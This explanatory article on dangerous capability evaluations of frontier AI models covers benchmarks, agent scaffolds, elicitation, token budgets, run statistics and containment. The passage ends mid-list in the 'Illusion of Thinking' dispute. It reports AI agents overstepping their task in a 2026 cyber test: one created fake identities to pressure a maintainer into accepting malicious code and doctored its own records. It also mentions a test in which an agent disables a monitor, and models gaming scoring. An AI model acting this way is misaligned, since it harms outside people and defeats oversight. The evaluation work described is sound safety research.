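# Dangerous capability evaluations for frontier AI models and how capabilities combine in one system

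## What dangerous capability evaluations are

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a defended computer network or guiding a novice through work on a biological weapon. Developers usually run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, what safeguards to apply and how closely to guard it against theft.

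The tests concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what current models can do. Because these models are general-purpose, one trained to write and repair software also acquires a good deal of knowledge about breaking it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave as a reason for testing that training can produce dangerous skills the developer did not seek and often did not foresee.

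Companies have acted on the results of these evaluations. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing beforehand could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than showing that the models can do so. In 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its model Astra while it strengthened protections. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded from its evaluations that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

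### Benchmarks, agents and red-teaming

The simplest instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that lets evaluators compare models. In ExploitBench, for example, evaluators give a model a software vulnerability and score whether it can develop a working attack from start to finish. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers used ExploitBench to compare the Chinese model Kimi K3 with other models.

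Many of the harms that worry people require a long series of actions, not just a good answer, so evaluators often test the model as an agent, which is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to work towards a goal in steps. A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, passes that text to the tools, returns the results, keeps notes and starts the next step. A poorly built scaffold can make a capable model look weak, so an agent's score reflects both the model and its scaffold.

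In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and adapt their attempts to the model's responses, whereas a benchmark task stays the same. A red-teamer whose first request fails will rephrase it, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or try something else, much as a real attacker would.

### Can it, would it, and do the safeguards hold?

People often confuse three questions about a dangerous model: whether it can do something harmful, whether it would, and whether its safeguards stop users from getting it to do so. Evidence about one question can be nearly useless for answering the others.

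A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, whether or not the model would normally use it. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for misuse, treats it as potential, since actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters screen the output. To measure that potential, evaluators try to remove or bypass safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and account controls meant to stop users getting dangerous help. If a model refuses to discuss pathogens, the evaluator learns very little about its knowledge of biology. According to OpenAI, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the company's models on simulated networks in 2026, it switched off the filters for cyber misuse to measure underlying capability.

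Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without being explicitly taught and that conflict with the model's intended use or safety standards. It tested capability and propensity separately. The capability results included accuracy on virology questions, while the only propensity assessment was of honesty and checked for cases where the model's output contradicted its own stored knowledge.

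A model can be dangerous even when it does what its user asks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user. A model may also break rules in a misguided effort to be helpful, yet have no dangerous capabilities.

A test designed to measure capability sometimes also produces evidence about propensity. In a 2026 cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened its controls (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

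Safeguards need separate tests on the released product, in which the protections are on and someone tries to get past them. Finding a dangerous capability with safeguards off does not predict what a member of the public could get from the released version. If the model is stolen, good results with safeguards on are little evidence of safety, because the thief can remove the safeguards.

Capability is usually the first of the three questions. Shevlane and colleagues proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A developer with such a model needs very strong evidence on the other two questions. The rule deliberately assumes the worst, which is practical because developers don't have to guess a model's intentions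 before deciding whether to treat it as dangerous.

### Where the tests came from

The field is young. In early 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread and sustain themselves without human help, before their wider release. As part of the GPT-4 work, the evaluators had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit.

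That May, Shevlane and colleagues set out a general case for evaluating "extreme" risks, by which they meant damage on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. They listed nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- planning over long periods
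- developing AI
- situational awareness (the model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test)
- self-proliferation (getting free of its developer and running copies of itself)

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers much the same concerns as this earlier list and explicitly includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge.

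In October 2023, the UK Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* identified six things future systems would need to be more generally capable: enhanced memory, improved planning and reasoning, improved accuracy, more autonomy, a better understanding of the physical world, and some ability to self-improve after release. These abilities have ordinary uses, but they also let a system act on hazardous knowledge, so evaluators measure them alongside more obviously dangerous skills. The paper suggested that metrics for these abilities could help governments monitor risks, but noted that there were no universally agreed metrics for the characteristics its experts considered riskiest. It also said that agents at the time, such as AutoGPT, frequently got stuck in loops.

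By July 2024, Google DeepMind was building a test suite for its Gemini models. In a talk that month, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) described four types of test: hacking challenges, persuasion studies with human participants, self-proliferation tasks, and "self-reasoning" tasks that an agent can finish only by working out facts about its own situation. Scores on most of the benchmarks rose by about 20% between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were two or three months apart. A few weeks of elicitation, or work to draw out a model's best performance, then added roughly another 30%. Phuong considered the tests so easy that passing them would not yet have justified drastic action.

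The models in this early work are now outdated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run. The 30% gain from elicitation in the early work still matters because it means that a low score may reflect a lack of effort by the tester. According to the Singapore Consensus, most risk evaluations still lean towards underestimating the worst case.

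### Who runs them

Developers do much of the testing. They know how they built the model and have deeper access to it than anyone outside the company, and Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for that knowledge and access. The obvious weakness is that the company is evaluating its own model while working toward a release date.

Governments have also set up bodies to test models. AISI, a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anthropic and OpenAI signed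 testing agreements with it in August 2024, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The 2026 agreements cover tests before public release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

Independent groups also run evaluations. METR is best known for work on how far models can act without supervision, and Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking skills for OpenAI and others. How much an outside group can learn depends on what the developer lets it see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.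 The paper proposed three levels of access, ranging from "black-box", where the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, to "white-box", where the evaluator can examine the model's internals and gets comprehensive information about it. The phrase "independently evaluated" is hard to interpret without knowing which level of access the evaluator had and for how many days.

Common methods are still being developed. NIST's centre has a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already had. The centre is taking public comments on the draft until February 2027.

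### From a feared harm to a list of abilities

The worry that "AI might escape and spread" is too vague to test, so evaluators write a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of who could cause a harm, how, and what they would need. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm before OpenAI tracks a risk.

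Self-proliferation is an example in which the "who" is the model itself. The steps below follow Shevlane and colleagues' description of the threat, and the tests come from the DeepMind suite that Phuong described. The tests match the steps only loosely, and Phuong called the link between her team's tests and its threat models very rough.

| Step in the threat | Ability it calls for | A test |
|---|---|---|
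| Break out of the local computing environment | Finding and exploiting a software flaw | Hacking challenges on deliberately vulnerable systems |
| Get past monitoring | Realising that a monitor exists and dealing with it | Write an email with a swear word in it while a monitor blocks swear words; the agent must disable the monitor |
| Earn money | Making something people want, or raising funds | Build a product people would pay for; edit a podcast so that a celebrity appears to ask for donations |
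| Run many copies | Managing accounts, money and computers | Set up an email account and a Bitcoin address |

Almost nothing in the last column is alarming on its own. A model that could only open an email account would be harmless, and even a model that was excellent at hacking would not get far by this route if it could not pay for a server. The danger comes from having enough of these abilities at once, which is why Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities.

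A model can still contribute to harm without every capability on the list, because a human accomplice, a hired worker or another AI system can supply a missing step. CSIS compares this to a ladder on which a novice, an expert and a state each start with different rungs in place, and AI adds some of the others. The same model may make little difference to a novice and a great deal to a well-equipped laboratory. The threat model therefore has to specify the actor, and a model's failure on one item is reassuring only if that actor could not fill the gap some other way.

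Evaluations also need to test whether a model can string steps together. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow, single-skill cyber challenges at least once. On a separate suite of full attack workflows, which require planning, adapting and recovering from failures, its average success rate was 59%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts any success over repeated tries and the second is an average, but they suggest why good results on separate skills cannot replace a test of the whole task.

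A threat model can also be wrong or omit an important route to harm, and every test based on it will then have the same flaw. Outside review would help, but it is often missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that OpenAI used input from external experts in its threat models, but an internal group approved them and no third party validated them.

Evaluators first design the evaluation by writing the threat model, choosing tasks, and deciding which tools the model gets and whose performance to compare it with. They measure the abilities separately before measuring them together in whole tasks, so that when the model fails a long task, they have some idea which ability was weak. Red-teamers then attack the model and its safeguards. Next, evaluators check for false results, which has become more important because, as Bengio and colleagues observed, models now more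 often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the scoring. The developer has a sound basis for deciding what to do only after this check. In practice, evaluators seldom follow the sequence this neatly. For example, after its agents acted against real people, AISI returned to the first step and reconsidered how it designed the tests.

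## Setting up the test: tools, budgets, baselines and containment

Evaluators use a threat model to decide which abilities to test. The tools, computing power and number of attempts they allow the AI model can change the result considerably.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually try to measure the best performance that someone could realistically get from a model. Attackers can rewrite their prompts, add tools and keep trying, so a model's performance under default settings is a poor guide to what they could do with it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* therefore recommends testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

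Success on a task is also stronger evidence than failure. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a model that completes a task shows that it can do at least that much. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have misread the instructions, refused, run out of computing budget or needed a missing tool. Evaluators who don't rule out these explanations can mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

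Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, warns of overfitting. If evaluators adjust their prompts until the model passes a particular set of tasks, its score on those tasks will overstate its general ability. They can avoid this by adjusting the prompts on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another.

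### Choosing the tasks

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, because a program can score hundreds of answers at once. However, a model that guesses among four options will get about 25% right, and a model can sometimes find the correct answer by eliminating wrong ones, even if it couldn't have written that answer itself. A real attacker has no list of options. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen therefore argued in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that evaluators learn much more from open-ended answers.

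Written answers are harder to mark. Evaluators often use a second language model to mark them, and the International Network advises checking its marks against human judgements on a representative sample. The Network also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily, even when something else matters more.

Agent tasks most closely resemble the harmful activity that evaluators worry about, and they often have a clear test of success. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These tasks cost more to build and run, and evaluators can mistake a fault in the environment for a weakness in the model. The tasks can also be simpler than real situations. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the public challenges that AISI first adapted as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing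 defenders who watch for intruders. AISI responded by building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can attempt a whole attack.

### Scaffold and tools

The threat model should determine the tools. If the imagined attacker has a command line and standard hacking software, the agent needs them too, or the test won't match the threat. The scaffold also has to manage the agent's history, since a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once and a long task can end early if the agent reaches that limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a scaffold that replaced earlier steps with a summary once the history passed 130,000 tokens (the fragments of text, usually shorter than a word, that language models read and write).

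Using the same scaffold for every model makes comparisons easier, but a prompt that suits one model may cause another to underperform. The International Network recommends always marking answers in the same way, but allowing prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. An evaluator who wants to both rank models and find the best each can do may have to run two versions of the test.

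### How much the token budget changes

An agent rereads much of its history at each step, so a long task can consume tens of millions of tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* capped each short cyber task at 2.5 million tokens but allowed up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. AISI expected that performance on the ranges would probably still improve with a larger budget.

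AISI knows that the low cap understates what models can do, but keeps it to compare models over time. Without the cap, recent models succeed at the short tasks so often that AISI can no longer use those tasks to measure how long a task the models can handle.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a small token budget can understate a model's capability. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a human expert roughly two hours. With 50 million, the estimated task length rose to about 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's cyber ranges would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with less than 30 million tokens.

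Many attackers could afford these budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and every run cost less than $60. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Evaluators spend much more than attackers because they have to repeat many tasks, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

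Larger token budgets help more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, although the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only about 0.3 points. AISI suggests that agents gain most when they can check their own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. A budget that is ample for medical questions may therefore be far too small for hacking.

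The best way to choose a budget is to plot the score against the number of tokens. If the score is still rising at the token limit, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. According to METR (2026), a raw score is enough when extra spending barely changes it, but otherwise the measure has to account for spending. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, also wants developers' safety frameworks to allow for realistic use with large budgets.

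Irregular has proposed another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is economical for testing, but an attacker might spend more on a valuable target, so results at that budget don't show the most the model can do.

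### One attempt or several

Language models give varying answers, so an agent may solve a task on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators use pass@1 for the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, models solved some challenges in 30% to 60% of runs. At a 30% success rate, the chance of at least one success (pass@k) is 76% in four attempts and 83% in five. Pass@k is more relevant when attackers can retry freely, and pass@1 when one failure would alert the defenders.

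The formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 20% across a set of tasks. If it has a 20% chance on every task, it will solve about 67% of them when given five attempts at each. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, five attempts at each will leave it at 20%. Evaluators therefore need to calculate pass@k for each task before taking the average.

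Repeated attempts also help more when someone can recognise a success. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Resubmitting raised scores by 25 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 without it. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, while a novice following a laboratory procedure may not.

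### How many runs, and how many tasks

A small number of runs leaves a lot of uncertainty, even when every run gives the same result. If an agent succeeds in all 12 of its runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is about 78%, because an agent with that success rate would have a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning, if all 12 runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22%.

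| Number of runs | If all succeed, the true rate is at least about | If none succeed, the true rate is at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 12 | 78% | 22% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

At a success rate of 22%, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Twelve failures are therefore weak evidence of safety if attackers can keep trying.

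Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's ranges in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and from about 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5, so these runs alone don't establish which is better.

Repeating each task more times reduces uncertainty about how the model performs on the tasks in the test, but not about how it performs on tasks the evaluator left out. Suppose a model always solves half of all relevant tasks and never solves the other half. If an evaluator picks ten tasks at random and runs each ten times, the score has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Running 100 different tasks once each takes the same number of runs and lowers the standard error to 5 points.

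This problem is acute for long tasks because they are expensive to build. AISI had only six short-suite tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every run. Even if those six were a random sample of tasks that long, solving them all would show with 95% confidence only that the model could solve more than about 61% of such tasks. To reflect the uncertainty from both tasks and runs, AISI recalculates its estimates 1,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of both.

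Full evaluations take a lot of compute. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports one that required five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. Twenty runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but the researchers found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Smaller token budgets may therefore be enough to rank models but not to find the limits of their capabilities. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

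### Safeguards and refusals

Switching off the filters around a model doesn't remove its refusal training, which is part of the model itself. Evaluators can sometimes get around refusals by rewording the task, but it is better to test a version that the developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, to stop refusing. Fine-tuning takes time and can damage other abilities, and outside evaluators often lack the access to do it. Testing a fine-tuned version matters especially when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone with enough skill could then train the model to stop refusing.

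If some refusals remain, evaluators should count them separately. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and correctly answers 45 of the other 60. Its score is 45% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. Neither figure reliably measures what the model knows, since the questions it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

### What to compare the model with

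A score of 10% could be impressive or poor, depending on how well others do on the same tasks. The easiest comparison is with an earlier model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a new model that consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than one its developer has already judged safe to release. This comparison saves work, but the new model might still be better at some narrow dangerous skill that the benchmarks miss, and the earlier judgement has to be sound.

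The time experts take on a task gives a sense of how hard it is, but experts are expensive and vary in speed. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its short cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It had only a few timings for the six longest tasks, where timings mattered most. METR points out that comparisons with people become less informative as models improve, because the models outperform people on many of the tasks.

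A comparison with novices is more useful when the worry is that a model will help people with little training. Some novices attempt the task with the model and others without it, and the difference in their results is the uplift. The Frontier Model Forum also describes a test that needs fewer resources and focuses on a bottleneck, a skill whose absence would stop the attack. If novices can't do the laboratory work an attack requires, even with the model's help, evaluators may not need to simulate the rest of the attack. This conclusion holds only if experts have identified the right bottleneck and the novices have no way around it.

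### Containment and the July 2026 incident

Evaluators who give an agent hacking tools and remove its safeguards also have to limit what it can reach. They usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts its access to outside systems, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. Internet access weakens this isolation, but AISI had routinely allowed it in cyber tests, partly so agents could download tools.

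The agents that acted against real people in July 2026 had internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which the institute tested seven models over 122 runs with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. Investigators found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

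In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. OpenAI reports that in the GPT-5.6 Sol run, a server on the public internet hosted attack code, but the setup didn't work.

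AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, after its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The investigation found no real-world harm from the activity, but AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had given the agents the access they used, so they hadn't broken out of the sandbox. Nobody had told them not to target outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. However, agents acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't explain every case. AISI could not be certain whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

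One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. This is a security problem, and it also makes the statistics less reliable, because runs that share material through the internet are no longer independent.

Other testers had similar trouble that summer. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks after three incidents, which the company blamed on a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. It resumed the tests in August with new safeguards.

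AISI ended its own pause later. It announced on 1 October that it was resuming most of its evaluation work after making three changes:

- **Internet access:** AISI tightened its controls, and staff must now justify giving an agent access instead of allowing it by default.
- **Monitoring:** New systems watch each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- **Test design:** Evaluators now assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

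The last change matters for measurement as well as safety, because a task with no legitimate solution can't show whether a model has the skill being tested.

### What a sealed test leaves out

An agent cut off from the internet lacks much of what a real attacker would use, including downloadable software, up-to-date information about security flaws, rented servers and people to deceive. It might then fail a task that it could have completed with one freely available program. In Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that testers need to get as close as possible to the actual threat. He and others have suggested giving some models controlled access to realistic online environments.

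Evaluators can recover part of this realism without giving the agent full internet access. They can put copies of software libraries and technical documents inside the sandbox, or allow connections to a short list of approved sites. The agent can then use only the resources that the designers thought to provide, so if it fails, evaluators should check whether it lacked something it needed.

People are harder to simulate, because a simulated software maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. Simulations can still reveal attempted attacks. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

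## Measuring reasoning and planning

Reasoning means drawing conclusions from available information, such as working out from an error message which software a server runs. Planning means choosing and ordering actions towards a goal, and changing them when something goes wrong. A hacker who has identified the server's software still has to decide whether to attack it now or look for passwords first, and what to do if the attack fails.

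Many tests score only the final answer, which can give a misleading picture of planning. A model may get the right answer because it remembers a similar problem, or the wrong one because it made a single slip in a good plan. The final answer also doesn't show how many mistakes the model made before reaching it, and on a real network one mistake might alert the defenders. To measure planning, evaluators have to look at the model's actions. They can check whether each action was allowed, how many actions the model needed, and whether it changed its approach after a failure.

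### Hard questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions in mathematics, the humanities, the natural sciences and other subjects. The questions are multiple-choice or short-answer, so a program can mark the responses. Each question has a definite answer that a quick internet search won't find.

The best model scored 8% when the benchmark came out in early 2025. By February 2026 the top score was about 38%, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper comparing human and model reasoning. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 had access to tools, so its score reflects more than the model's own ability.

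Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests knowledge as well as reasoning. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong may have reasoned badly, or it may never have learned some property of the compound. The same is true of HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable 5.2 on HLE-Diamond in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Neither version tests much planning, because the model never has to act, see what happens and adjust.

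### Puzzles without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of small video games that come with no instructions. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. It has to experiment to learn what the keys do, work out the rules, identify the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so specialist knowledge is little help.

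The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people playing the game for the first time. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. A program that tried everything might eventually win, but it would take so many actions that it would score badly.

The foundation also had to stop models from doing well by practising on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the correct colours, although the prompt never gave the colour code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that Gemini's training had included ARC puzzles. It concluded that private test puzzles must differ in kind from the public ones, because otherwise developers could train a model on millions of puzzles similar to the public ones.

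In March 2026, people could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, while the leading models scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other scaffold uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the history when it gets long.

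| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the adapted scaffold than at the highest setting with the standard one. The adapted scaffold also made Astra less expensive to run at every setting. The standard scaffold therefore largely measured how well Astra performed after losing its earlier reasoning.

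In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this in August, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in an official test that discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that comparisons are fair only if no company gets special settings. ARC Prize's position makes sense for ranking models, but the adapted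 result is more useful for judging danger.

The record of Astra's moves is more informative about planning than the percentage. With the adapted scaffold and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models learned to finish the games.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is planning in the full sense, including revision, although ARC Prize points out that the model and its tools produced the result together.

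### Choosing experiments

Scientists often have to decide which experiment to run next when each one is expensive. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested proposes an experiment, a second model writes the code and reports the result, and the first model then decides what to try next. The second model is the same in every run, which limits how much the tested model's programming skill affects the score. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

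Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, to work under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They compared how much compute the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide mainly because results differed so much between tasks. The model refused one of the eight tasks, and the researchers treated that refusal as missing data. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

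How fast models appear to be improving depends heavily on the measure. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, which means they are getting to good results much faster. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they use, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

The transcripts show weaknesses that the multiplier does not measure. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' official submissions and found none that contained a truly new component, though the human experts produced none either.

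TasteVal's tasks are tidier than real research because the model can always check its score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts never tried the harder version. TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, whereas scientists have to choose their own. METR also tests judgement as part of its work on how long models can act without help.

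### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, falls to almost zero once a puzzle gets long enough. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder, using a simulator to check every move. The size at which accuracy collapsed varied by model and puzzle. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The team took these results to show a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

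Much of the argument that followed was about the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The plan is short. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

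moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten. Someone who understands the three-part plan for solving it could still lose track of the disks while writing out 1,023 moves. Apple's test required the full list of moves, so a failure could mean that the model had no plan or that it made a mistake in carrying one out.

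Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections:

- **Output limits:** At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out at around 13 disks. Some models also cut their lists short and wrote that they were doing so to save space.
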